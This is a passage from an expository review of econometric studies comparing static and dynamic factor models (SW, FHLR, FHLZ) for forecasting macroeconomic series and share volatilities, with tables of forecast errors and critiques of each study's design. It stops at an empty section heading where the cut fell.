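FHLR did better in two European studies. Christian Schumacher, in *Forecasting German GDP using alternative factor models based on large datasets* (2007), used 124 series from 1978 to early 2004. Ard den Reijer, in *Forecasting Dutch GDP using large scale factor models* (2005), used 370 series from 1980 to 2002. Both found that FHLR forecast gross domestic product more accurately than SW. (For comparisons that include more factor methods, Forni and colleagues refer to Schumacher's article and to a 2008 meta-analysis by Sandra Eickmeier and Christina Ziegler.)

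These panels differ from the American ones in ways that could favour FHLR. They contain more series than quarters, with 124 series for 105 quarters in Germany and 370 for 92 in the Netherlands. In a short sample, SW has few observations to estimate its regression coefficients, so the restrictions in FHLR may reduce estimation error by more than they increase misspecification error. But each study covers one target in one country, and a sample of about 100 quarters leaves few forecasts to compare once enough data is set aside for estimation. The results are therefore weaker evidence than a comparison over many targets would be.

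### The number of factors can decide the winner

The studies above report which method had the smaller errors, but this result can depend on the settings. Di Bonaventura, Forni and Pattarin (2018), in *The Forecasting Performance of Dynamic Factor Models with Vintage Data*, varied the settings systematically. They used 107 monthly US series as the statistical offices first published them, so their forecasts do not benefit from later revisions. They estimated each model on seven years of data and made 149 one-month-ahead forecasts, from February 2005 to June 2017.

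The table gives relative MSFEs for the full panel, with the number of static factors chosen by either Bai and Ng's criterion or Ahn and Horenstein's ratio of successive eigenvalues. The benchmark is an AR with four lags.

| Target | Choice of $r$ | SW, factors and own past | SW, factors only | FHLR, common part only | FHLR, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | Bai-Ng | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
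| Industrial production | Eigenvalue ratio | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Unemployment rate | Bai-Ng | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | Eigenvalue ratio | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Core consumer prices | Bai-Ng | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Core consumer prices | Eigenvalue ratio | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Purchasing managers' index | Bai-Ng | 0.95 | 2.17 | 2.63 | 2.46 |
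| Purchasing managers' index | Eigenvalue ratio | 0.97 | 2.76 | 3.41 | 3.19 |

The comparison for industrial production depends on the criterion used to choose the number of factors. With Bai and Ng's criterion, FHLR's squared errors are 15 per cent smaller than SW's, but with the eigenvalue ratio the two methods are practically equal.

The choice of series had effects of similar size. Dropping all price series from the panel lowered FHLR's relative MSFE for industrial production from 0.90 to 0.80 with the number of factors set by Bai and Ng's criterion. For unemployment, it lowered SW's relative MSFE from 0.84 to 0.76 with the number set by Onatski's method.

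Di Bonaventura and colleagues tried 180 combinations of model version, panel and criterion for each target. The best of so many will usually look good even if none has a real advantage. They state in the abstract that both methods outperform the AR for consumer prices, but SW did so in only about 10 per cent of its combinations and FHLR in about 30 per cent. The best relative MSFE was 0.96. They report no tests of whether the differences are statistically significant.

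### Adding an idiosyncratic forecast the wrong way

The purchasing managers' index, a survey of manufacturers, produced by far the largest differences. SW beat the AR when its regression included past values of the index, but without them its squared errors were more than twice the AR's. FHLR did even worse, and adding an idiosyncratic forecast hardly helped.

This is surprising, because the idiosyncratic forecast is supposed to supply the information in the series' own past. The likely reason is that Di Bonaventura and colleagues, following D'Agostino and Giannone, predicted the idiosyncratic component from past values of the whole series rather than from past values of the component itself.

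A simple example shows how costly this can be. Suppose the common and idiosyncratic components each have variance 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 with their previous value, and the forecaster knows the common component $\chi_T$. The best forecast of the series is

$$0.9\chi_T + 0.9\xi_T = 0.9x_T,$$

with an error variance of 0.19, the same as for an AR. The best prediction of the idiosyncratic component from $x_T$ alone is $0.45x_T$, because only half of the movement in $x_T$ is idiosyncratic. Adding this to the common forecast gives

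$$0.9\chi_T + 0.45x_T = 1.35\chi_T + 0.45\xi_T.$$

The sum overstates the effect of the common component by half and understates that of the idiosyncratic component by half. Its error variance is 0.39, about twice the AR's. Leaving out the idiosyncratic forecast raises this to 0.60, about three times the AR's.

SW avoids this problem because its regression estimates the coefficients on the factors and on the target's own past jointly. FHLR can avoid it too, either by subtracting the estimated common component before forecasting the remainder, or by putting its factors into SW's regression. *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment* (Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2017) includes both SW's regression with FHLR's factors and FHLR's own forecasting equation among its models for US data. Studies may therefore be testing quite different forecasts under the name FHLR.

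### Window length and the European evidence

The length of the estimation window can also favour one method. Della Marra (2017), in *A forecasting performance comparison of dynamic factor models*, used 176 monthly European series to forecast industrial production and consumer price inflation from 2001 to 2015. The relative MSFEs are:

| Horizon in months | Production, SW | Production, FHLR | Inflation, SW | Inflation, FHLR |
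|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 1.02 |

For production the methods are almost equal, as in the second US study. For inflation FHLR is more accurate at every horizon. (FHLZ, which Della Marra also tested, was close to FHLR for production and as good or better for inflation.)

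Part of FHLR's lead for inflation may come from the design of the comparison. Della Marra chose each method's settings by their performance on data up to 2000. For SW's inflation forecasts, this selected four factors, nine lags of inflation and a 12-year window. Della Marra then shortened the window to seven years to match FHLR's but kept SW's other settings, although a shorter window would normally need fewer lags. At the 24-month horizon, SW therefore had to estimate at least 13 coefficients from at most 60 pairs of months, while FHLR used a single static factor. Even so, none of the differences between SW and FHLR over the full period was statistically significant.

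### The period affects the gains and the ranking

The European results also depend on the years included. Before May 2008, the relative MSFE for production six months ahead was 1.15 for SW and 1.03 for FHLR, so neither beat the AR. Over the full period to 2015, the figures were 0.68 and 0.66, so both beat the AR by nearly the same margin. Most of the improvement came after the first crisis, when the AR's squared errors accumulated much faster than those of the factor models.

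In *(Un)predictability and macroeconomic stability*, D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico examined 131 monthly US series together with forecasts from the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters. They found that inflation and real activity had become much harder to predict, relative to naive forecasts, since the mid-1980s, when the economy became calmer. FHLR's lead during the Great Moderation thus comes from a period when forecasts of every kind had little advantage over simple benchmarks. Boivin and Ng's sample includes earlier decades when the economy was more predictable, which may partly explain why they reached a different conclusion.

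The benchmark can matter as much as the period. Leroux and colleagues found that a univariate model with one autoregressive term and one lagged shock predicted changes in US inflation better than the models that used the large panel. So a factor model that beats an AR model for inflation may still lose to another univariate model.

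## The three-way comparison on US data, and what instability does

In their 2018 study, Forni and colleagues added FHLZ to the comparison to test whether forecasts improve without the assumption of finitely many static factors. Their panel contains 115 monthly US series and starts in 1959. They used rolling ten-year windows to forecast 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, and the forecasts cover the calm years after 1985, the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, and the recovery.

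### Settings chosen on data before 1985

Forni and colleagues chose the settings for each method by how accurately it forecast industrial production and consumer prices up to January 1985. They then used the production settings for all real variables and the price settings for all nominal ones.

For SW, they first varied the number of factors without lags. Six factors worked best for production and five for prices. They then added up to 15 lags of the target, the factors, or both, using the Akaike or the Bayesian criterion to choose the number. Every addition made the forecasts worse, slightly with lags of the target alone and badly with lags of both.

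This is weaker evidence against factor lags than it seems. With six factors, 15 lags would require estimating 96 factor coefficients from only 99 observations at the six-month horizon, and the Akaike criterion tends to select far too many coefficients in such regressions. One or two fixed lags would have required far fewer coefficients, but the search used the two criteria to select the number of lags.

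In the final comparison, SW and FHLR therefore used only the current month's factors. FHLZ also forecast each idiosyncratic component from its own past, so it was the only one of the three to use the target's history directly.

The bandwidths were 30 for FHLZ and 40 for FHLR, far above the four that the cube-root rule gives for 120 months. With a bandwidth of 30, the six-month forecast in the earlier example, where the common component has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8, retains 21 per cent of the current deviation from the mean, close to the correct 26 per cent. The FHLZ forecasts were averages over 100 random orderings of the series.

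Forni and colleagues based their discussion of SW on the version with five factors, a number chosen in hindsight because it forecast production better after 1985 than the six chosen beforehand. With six factors, SW's average relative MSFE before the crisis would have been 1.19 instead of 1.10.

### Before the crisis and over the full sample

| Target and horizon | FHLZ, to 2007 | FHLR, to 2007 | SW, to 2007 | FHLZ, to 2014 | FHLR, to 2014 | SW, to 2014 |
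|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, 6 months | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Production, 12 months | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Production, 24 months | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| **Production, mean** | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Inflation, 6 months | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Inflation, 12 months | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
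| Inflation, 24 months | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| **Inflation, mean** | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

Before the crisis, FHLZ was the most accurate method for both targets at 6 and 12 months, while FHLR was slightly better at 24. Over the full sample, FHLZ was less accurate than both static methods for production. It was still the best of the three for inflation on average, but hardly better than the AR.

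FHLR's results before the crisis show that a static method can achieve much of FHLZ's advantage over SW. For production, the mean falls from 1.10 with SW to 0.98 with FHLR and 0.90 with FHLZ. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from the switch from SW to FHLR, which mainly changes the weights of the series in the factors and keeps the assumption of finitely many static factors.

In the abstract, Forni and colleagues say that FHLZ significantly outperformed the other two methods during the calm period. The p-values of their Diebold-Mariano tests are:

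| Comparison, to 2007 | Production, 6 | 12 | 24 | Inflation, 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHLZ against AR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| FHLZ against SW | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| FHLZ against FHLR | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| FHLR against SW | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| SW against AR | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

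The p-values exceed 0.5 exactly where the first method did worse, so the tests appear to be one-sided. A two-sided test, which does not assume in advance which method is better, would double those below 0.5. FHLZ's lead over SW for production would then have p-values of about 0.10 to 0.14, and its lead over FHLR would not be significant at any horizon. Forni and colleagues also ended the test period in 2007 partly because the ranking changed afterwards, which makes the p-values lower than they should be. The evidence that FHLZ beat the AR in these years is fairly strong, but the evidence that it beat the static methods is only suggestive.

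Forni and colleagues also tested three rival methods. The three-pass regression filter of Kelly and Pruitt builds factors from the predictors most relevant to the target. A method by Doz, Giannone and Reichlin estimates static factors by maximum likelihood. Bayesian regression, as proposed by De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin, uses all the series but shrinks their coefficients towards zero.

| Mean relative MSFE | Three-pass filter | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian regression |
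|---|---|---|---|
| Production, to 2007 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Production, to 2014 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Inflation, to 2007 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Inflation, to 2014 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.97 |

The three-pass filter nearly matched FHLZ for inflation before the crisis, and over the full sample Bayesian regression was slightly better than FHLZ because of its forecasts 24 months ahead. None of the three methods beat the AR model for production over the full sample.

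### The crisis, month by month

Forni and colleagues followed the changes in ranking with the moving-window test of Giacomini and Rossi, averaging over 61 months centred on each date.

For production, FHLZ's lead at 12 and 24 months was growing before the crisis but then reversed sharply. SW and FHLR became significantly more accurate than both FHLZ and the AR, and the AR became significantly more accurate than FHLZ. For inflation, all three factor methods became less accurate compared with the AR, but their ranking relative to each other changed little.

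Almost all the production paths were moving back towards their earlier levels at the end of the sample, which Forni and colleagues read as a return to the pattern before the crisis. Little data supports this reading. If the errors are dated by the month being forecast, only the last two windows contain no recession months. The paths would turn back as the recession months left the window, even if the methods performed equally well after the recession.

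They attribute these results to two kinds of instability. The first is in the target series itself. Average growth in production fell sharply in 2008, which made every method's forecasts worse, including the AR's. Inflation had two outliers but kept a stable mean, so the AR's forecasts worsened less. The second is in the relationships among the 115 series, which the factor methods use and the AR ignores. For production, SW and FHLR improved relative to the AR because instability affected them less. FHLZ's relative performance declined because it relies more on stable autocovariances than SW and FHLR do.

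FHLZ forecasts every horizon from the estimated autocovariances, whereas SW and FHLR fit their regressions directly to the target. A short crisis can distort autocovariances badly. Suppose a 120-month window has an 18-month recession in the middle, during which every series has three times its usual standard deviation. At a lag of 12 months, only six of the 108 pairs of months lie entirely within the recession. If the data are uncorrelated over time, those six pairs account for 62 per cent of the variance of the autocovariance estimate. The same problem affects SW's regression at a horizon of 12 months, but FHLZ relies on many such estimates at once. Forni and colleagues did not remove outliers, which would have reduced the problem for all the methods.

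Their evidence for the second kind of instability is a graph of the running total of the squared values of all the standardised series, which climbs much faster during the recession. This shows that the series moved more, but not that their delays or correlations changed. If all movements had grown in the same proportion, the correct forecasting coefficients would have stayed the same. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by estimating FHLZ without the crisis months.

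### The other series, and the 23 left out

Forni and colleagues also forecast the rest of the panel over the full sample. They first set aside 23 series, including those on housing, for which the AR beat all three factor methods by at least 10 per cent at one or more horizons. The table gives average relative MSFEs for the remaining 92.

| Category | FHLZ, 6 months | FHLR, 6 months | SW, 6 months | FHLZ, 12 months | FHLR, 12 months | SW, 12 months |
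|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Employment | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Inventories | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Prices | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Wages | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Interest rates | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 1.52 |
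| Money | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Exchange rates | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Stock prices | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 1.34 |

Forni and colleagues conclude that FHLR is best for real variables and FHLZ for nominal ones. But in the nominal categories other than money, FHLZ leads mostly because it matches the AR while SW and FHLR do worse. The static methods' settings may partly explain their weaker results. Forni and colleagues left the target's past values out of the SW and FHLR regressions because they did not help forecast consumer prices before 1985, then used the same equations for interest rates and share prices.

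FHLZ's results also vary less from series to series. At six months, its relative MSFE runs from 0.82 at the 5th percentile to 1.22 at the 95th, compared with 0.65 to 1.38 for SW. Its median is 0.99, against 1.04 for FHLR and 1.12 for SW. FHLZ's median would probably be higher with the other 23 series included. If it beat the AR for just over half of the 92 series and for none of the 23, it would have beaten the AR for about 40 per cent of the whole panel.

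These figures suggest another reason why the ranking changed in 2008. FHLZ's forecasts may stay closer to the AR forecasts than those of SW and FHLR do. Staying close to the AR helps in calm years, when other series contain little useful information about the target, but reduces accuracy in a crisis, when they contain a lot. This would fit the large gains of SW and FHLR for unemployment even if the autocovariances had not changed.

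### Does the weak common component explain the gains?

In *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak* (2024), Barigozzi and Hallin cite the 2018 study as empirical support for their claim that the weak common component lets the dynamic model outperform the static one even when the static assumptions hold. But the 2018 study reports this result only when summarizing the 2017 simulations, where the weak component was zero, and not for real data.

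The weak component could still explain FHLZ's gains on US data, since SW's regression had no factor lags to capture delayed responses. If it does, FHLZ should improve most on SW for series with a large weak component. The next table compares the weak shares that Gersing and colleagues estimated for individual series with the ratio of FHLZ's average relative MSFE to SW's in the matching category. Ratios below one favour FHLZ.

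| Series | Weak share of variance | Category | FHLZ/SW, 6 months | FHLZ/SW, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly earnings, goods production | 32.9% | Wages | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Monetary base | 30.9% | Money | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Consumer price inflation | 10.8% | Prices | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate | 10.7% | Unemployment rate | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| One-year Treasury rate | 5.0% | Interest rates | 0.75 | 0.64 |
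| Industrial production | 1.2% | Industrial production | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The expected pattern does not appear. Unemployment and consumer prices have almost the same weak share, yet SW wins clearly for one and FHLZ for the other. FHLZ's largest advantage is for interest rates, which have the second-smallest share.

The crisis may obscure the pattern, but the results before 2008 do not fit it either. For industrial production, with a weak share of 1.2 per cent, FHLZ's mean relative MSFE was 18 per cent below SW's. For inflation, with a share nine times as large, it was only 10 per cent below.

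The weak component of production is also too small to account for the gap between SW and FHLZ, which at six months is 20 per cent of the AR's MSFE. Because the target is a six-month average, that MSFE would be about a sixth of the monthly variance if monthly growth rates were uncorrelated. The gap would then be 3.3 per cent of the monthly variance, almost three times the entire weak component. Positive correlation between months would normally make the gap larger.

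The forecast horizons are also a problem for the explanation, because a one-month delay has almost no effect on a forecast six months ahead, as the slow-series example showed. The weak component cannot explain why FHLR beat SW before the crisis either, because neither method included factor lags.

The two studies differ in ways that weaken this comparison. Gersing and colleagues used data up to August 2025 and replaced several crisis months, while Forni and colleagues kept the crisis and stopped in 2014. Gersing and colleagues measured consumer prices by monthly log changes and kept the one-year interest rate in levels, while Forni and colleagues used monthly changes in yearly inflation and in interest rates. The weak shares are also based on eight static factors, while SW used five, so SW may have missed some pervasive movement as well. Gersing and colleagues report broadly similar shares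 with six factors. Finally, one series may not represent its category.

A proper test would estimate the weak components and the forecasts on the same data, and add a few factor lags to SW. On current evidence, the weak component may contribute to FHLZ's gains for money and wages but does not explain the overall pattern. The separate idiosyncratic forecasts, the weighting of the series and the averaging over 100 orderings are at least as plausible sources of the advantage.

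### European data

Forni and colleagues repeated the exercise on 176 monthly euro-area series from January 1985 to August 2016. Before the crisis, the three methods ranked as they did on US data, but all forecast inflation badly relative to the AR model. Over the full sample, FHLR was best by a small margin for both production and inflation.

Della Marra also used 176 European series, but chose the window length and the kernel along with the other settings. The relative MSFEs before May 2008 were:

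| Horizon in months | Production, SW | Production, FHLR | Production, FHLZ | Inflation, SW | Inflation, FHLR | Inflation, FHLZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

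At the 6- and 12-month horizons, FHLZ was again the most accurate of the three methods in the calm period. Its lead over SW for inflation was significant at the 1 per cent level, but SW was at a disadvantage because it had to estimate coefficients on nine inflation lags from a seven-year window.

The crisis had a different effect than in the US. FHLZ's relative MSFE for production six months ahead fell from 0.92 before May 2008 to 0.66 over the whole period to 2015, about the same as for FHLR and SW. For inflation it was 0.85, better than either. In the moving-window tests, FHLR tended to beat FHLZ for production during the two European recessions, and SW beat both at 12 and 24 months from the first recession onwards. FHLZ's performance therefore worsened somewhat relative to the static methods, but it did not deteriorate sharply relative to the AR. Della Marra's settings for production (a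 12-year window, a Parzen kernel and a fixed number of shocks) may have made FHLZ more robust, but no experiment separates their effects from those of differences between the two economies.

The division between real and nominal variables did not hold in Europe. Della Marra found that FHLZ was generally the most accurate factor method for real variables, with no consistent winner for nominal ones. Six months ahead, FHLZ's average relative MSFE was 0.80 for interest rates but 1.55 for wages, compared with 1.14 for FHLR on wages. Whether the target is real or nominal is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing between FHLZ and FHLR.

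### Models that allow for change, and the pandemic

If unstable relationships hurt FHLZ, one remedy is to let those relationships change over time. Barigozzi, Hallin and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Varying General Dynamic Factor Models and the Measurement of Financial Connectedness*, extend FHLZ's estimator to locally stationary series, whose behaviour changes slowly enough to look stationary over short periods. They prove that the estimated responses to shocks converge to the true ones as the number of series and the number of time periods grow.

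Barigozzi and colleagues apply the model to daily price ranges of stocks and find that long-run connections between them strengthen during financial turmoil. They do not compare forecasts, so their results don't show whether the method would have improved forecasts in 2008. A model of gradual change may also adapt too slowly to a sudden break, and using only recent data makes the spectral estimates noisier.

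The US and European comparisons of SW, FHLR and FHLZ described here all end before the pandemic, which caused even larger swings than 2008. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (Hiraki, Chib and Omori, 2026) covers the pandemic, using 20 quarterly US series up to the third quarter of 2024. Its models combine three factors with a vector autoregression and let the size of the shocks change over time. The static versions forecast price variables one quarter ahead better early in the pandemic, but the dynamic versions overtook them in 2021. Hiraki and colleagues suggest that the first shock was too unusual for past persistence to be a useful guide, whereas the inflation that followed was persistent.

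These results are little help in choosing between SW and FHLZ, because "dynamic" means something different here. In the dynamic versions, each factor follows an autoregression with one lag, while in the static versions the factors have no persistence of their own. In both, every series loads only on the current quarter's factors. Both also include a vector autoregression with four lags of all 20 series, which can capture delayed responses. The comparison therefore tests whether it helps to model the persistence of the factors, not whether it helps to give each series its own pattern of delays.

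## Evidence from financial panels

Unlike output or inflation, daily share returns are nearly uncorrelated over time, so past returns barely help to predict whether a share will rise or fall tomorrow. Volatility, the typical size of a return regardless of its sign, is much more persistent. *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection* (Ammon and Heinz, 2026) measures a share's monthly volatility as the square root of the sum of 21 squared daily returns. Averaged over the S&P 500 firms in each of five industries, one month's volatility had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.75 with the previous month's, and the correlation faded slowly at longer lags.

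The static and dynamic models give nearly the same forecasts for returns, because returns have almost no correlation over time, and a panel without such correlation has no weak common component. Both models then forecast little more than the mean return. Volatilities are a better test, since one share's volatility may react to a common shock later than another's. But much of a share's volatility is idiosyncratic and predictable from its own past, so the comparison is fair only if both models forecast that part equally well.

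### From two dynamic models to a prediction interval

Nobody observes volatility directly. Barigozzi and Hallin (2019), in *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities*, estimate it from the errors of a first dynamic model and then forecast it with a second one:

1. Apply FHLZ to the panel of daily returns $x_{it}$ and forecast each idiosyncratic component from its own past. The one-day forecast error is $s_{it} = e_{it} + v_{it}$, where $e_{it}$ is the effect of today's common shocks and $v_{it}$ is today's idiosyncratic shock.
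2. Use $h_{it} = \log s_{it}^2$ as the measure of log-volatility.
3. Apply FHLZ to the panel of log-volatilities, add the common and idiosyncratic forecasts, and convert the sum into a volatility forecast, $\hat s_{i,T+1} = \exp(\hat h_{i,T+1}/2)$.
4. Divide each past error by the volatility forecast for its day, and find the quantiles $\hat q_i$ of these ratios over a recent period such as a year.
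5. For a 90 per cent interval, combine the return forecast with the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles:

$$\left[\hat x_{i,T+1} + \hat s_{i,T+1}\,\hat q_i(0.05),\;\; \hat x_{i,T+1} + \hat s_{i,T+1}\,\hat q_i(0.95)\right].$$

Step 4 removes the need to assume a distribution for the returns and corrects a bias from the logarithm. If the errors are normal with a constant standard deviation of 2 per cent, $\hat s$ is only about 1.06 per cent, because the logarithm gives very small errors a lot of weight. The 95 per cent quantile of the ratios is then 3.10 instead of the usual 1.645, which gives the correct upper bound of 3.29 per cent.

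Days with almost no error also cause a problem, because their log-volatilities are large negative numbers. An error of 1 per cent gives 0, but an error of 0.01 per cent gives −9.2. Barigozzi and Hallin therefore replace errors below a threshold with the threshold. Their proofs require this, though the method also worked well without it.

A single day's error is also a very noisy measure of volatility. Even with normal errors and constant volatility, $h_{it}$ would have a variance of 4.9, compared with 0.10 for the logarithm of a sum of 21 squared daily returns. The second model therefore has to extract persistent movement from very noisy data. Barigozzi and Hallin chose a bandwidth of 17 for log-volatilities and 2 for returns. With a bandwidth of 2, the only autocovariance used is the one at a lag of one day, at half weight.

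They prove that both stages converge, but this gives little assurance for a panel of 90 shares like theirs. The error bound for the second stage includes the bandwidth divided by $\sqrt n$, which is 1.8 for that panel, before constants and logarithmic factors. In simulations with 100 or 200 series and 1,000 days, intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of returns contained 85 to 91 per cent when they used no threshold.

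### The comparison with GARCH

Barigozzi and Hallin applied the method to daily returns on 90 shares in the S&P 100 from January 2000 to September 2013. They forecast each of the 1,948 trading days from January 2006 onwards. The benchmark was a GARCH model for each share, the standard univariate model of volatility, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's squared return and yesterday's variance:

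$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + \gamma x_{t-1}^2 + \beta\sigma_{t-1}^2.$$

The table gives averages over the 90 shares, with a threshold of 0.25 per cent and quantiles from the past year. Widths are in percentage points.

| Intended coverage | Coverage, dynamic | Coverage, GARCH | Width, dynamic | Width, GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 71.4% | 67.9% | 3.58 | 3.41 |
| 80% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 4.65 | 4.52 |
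| 90% | 90.1% | 89.7% | 6.19 | 6.08 |
| 95% | 94.5% | 94.6% | 7.77 | 7.63 |
| 99% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 12.44 | 12.25 |

In these figures, GARCH is closer than the dynamic method to the intended coverage at four of the five levels, and its intervals are narrower at all five. This doesn't support Barigozzi and Hallin's conclusion that the dynamic method covers slightly better with intervals of similar width. Without a threshold, GARCH is closer at every level. The dynamic method does better at the 90 and 95 per cent levels if the quantiles come from the past six months, but Barigozzi and Hallin based their recommended thresholds and periods on results from the same evaluation years. They also chose the bandwidths and the number of shocks using the full sample, including the years they forecast.

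Their formal test looks more favourable to the dynamic method. For each share, it uses only the days on which exactly one of the two intervals contained the return, and compares how often each method's interval did so. At the 90 per cent level, with one-year quantiles, the dynamic method did significantly better for 41 shares and GARCH for 11. At the 95 per cent level, the counts were 18 and 11. However, a method can do better on this test just by giving wider intervals. The dynamic intervals at the 90 per cent level were 1.9 per cent wider on average. With normal returns, that alone would raise coverage by about 0.65 percentage points, more than the 0.4 points observed.

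Even a clear win over GARCH would not show that delayed loadings help, because the dynamic method also uses information from the other 89 shares, measures volatility differently and models its logarithm. A similar two-stage method with static factors, by Rémy Chicheportiche and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, would have been a more informative benchmark. Barigozzi and Hallin mention this method but did not include it in their comparison.

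The errors also suggest that the forecasts missed something predictable. If the intervals used all the available information, a miss today would not make a miss tomorrow more likely. For the 90 per cent intervals, a test rejected independence between misses for 32 of the 90 shares, when chance would produce four or five rejections. None of these rejections remains significant after a strict correction for testing 90 shares at once. Barigozzi and Hallin suspect the cause is links within sectors, especially finance and energy, which separate autoregressions for each idiosyncratic component can't capture.

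### Linking the idiosyncratic components

Barigozzi, Cho and Owens (2022), in *FNETS*, add such links. They remove the dynamic common component and then model the remainders jointly:

$$\boldsymbol\xi_t = A_1\boldsymbol\xi_{t-1} + \dots + A_d\boldsymbol\xi_{t-d} + \text{idiosyncratic shocks}.$$

A penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, which gives the sparse vector autoregression mentioned earlier.

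The order of the two steps matters because a sparse vector autoregression can fail if the common influence on the panel isn't removed first. Barigozzi and colleagues illustrate this with 46 daily volatility series covering 252 days from March 2008 to March 2009. A vector autoregression with five lags has 230 coefficients in each equation and only 247 days to estimate them. A penalty could make estimation feasible if most of the true coefficients were zero. But the largest eigenvalue of the spectral density matrix at frequency zero rises linearly as series are added, which indicates a common influence on the whole panel. When they fitted the autoregression without removing that influence, they found no meaningful sparse pattern of links.

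Jianqing Fan, Ricardo Masini and Marcelo Medeiros developed a static counterpart to FNETS that removes static factors before estimating sparse links. Comparing the two methods would not isolate the effect of delayed loadings, because they also estimate the links differently. FNETS uses the estimated autocovariances of the idiosyncratic components, while the static method first estimates the components themselves. As with FHLZ, the bandwidth of the spectral estimate adds a term to FNETS's error bound.

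Barigozzi and colleagues also analyse a version of their forecasts that assumes finitely many static factors. Comparing the two versions, with the same sparse model for the remainder, would better isolate the effect of choosing dynamic over static factors.

### Static and dynamic factors on the same volatilities

Ammon and Heinz directly compared static and dynamic factor models by forecasting the logarithm of monthly volatility one month ahead for S&P 500 shares. Each 120-month window contained an average of 445 shares, and the 421 forecasts run from January 1990 to February 2025.

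The static model regresses next month's volatility on this month's principal components, as in SW. The dynamic model is FHLZ with a bandwidth of 10, averaged over 100 random orderings. Both forecast the idiosyncratic part of each share's volatility with the same univariate model, an ARMA(1,1), which has one autoregressive term and one lagged shock, so neither gains an obvious advantage from how that part is treated.

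They also tested two extended static models. One adds last month's factors to the regression, and the other adds the share's own latest volatility. Three further models use no factors. The first fits a separate ARMA(1,1) to each share, the second uses one pair of ARMA coefficients for each industry, and the third uses one pair for the whole market.

The error measure is the average squared logarithm of the ratio of forecast to realised variance. It splits into a shared error, when the forecasts for all shares are too high or too low together, and a relative error in the differences between shares.

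| Model | Total error | Shared error | Relative error | Portfolio volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static factors | 0.501 | 0.154 | 0.347 | 10.09% |
| Static, with last month's factors | 0.502 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 10.55% |
| Static, with own latest volatility | 0.505 | 0.155 | 0.351 | 10.20% |
| Dynamic factors (FHLZ) | 0.495 | 0.157 | 0.338 | 9.87% |
| Separate ARMA for each share | 0.502 | 0.160 | 0.342 | 9.78% |
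| ARMA, same coefficients within an industry | 0.495 | 0.161 | 0.335 | 9.27% |
| ARMA, same coefficients for all shares | 0.496 | 0.161 | 0.335 | 9.13% |

The dynamic model's error is 1.2 per cent smaller than the static model's. Ammon and Heinz do not report a test of this difference, which is small even after allowing for noise in the target. (With normal daily returns and constant volatility within the month, a perfect forecast would still have an error of about 0.10.)

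Most of the accuracy comes from a share's own past. Compared with separate ARMA models, static factors reduce the error by only 0.2 per cent and dynamic factors by 1.4 per cent. Ammon and Heinz did not run the factor models without the idiosyncratic forecasts, so we cannot tell from the table how much accuracy those forecasts add.

### Do delayed responses explain the difference?

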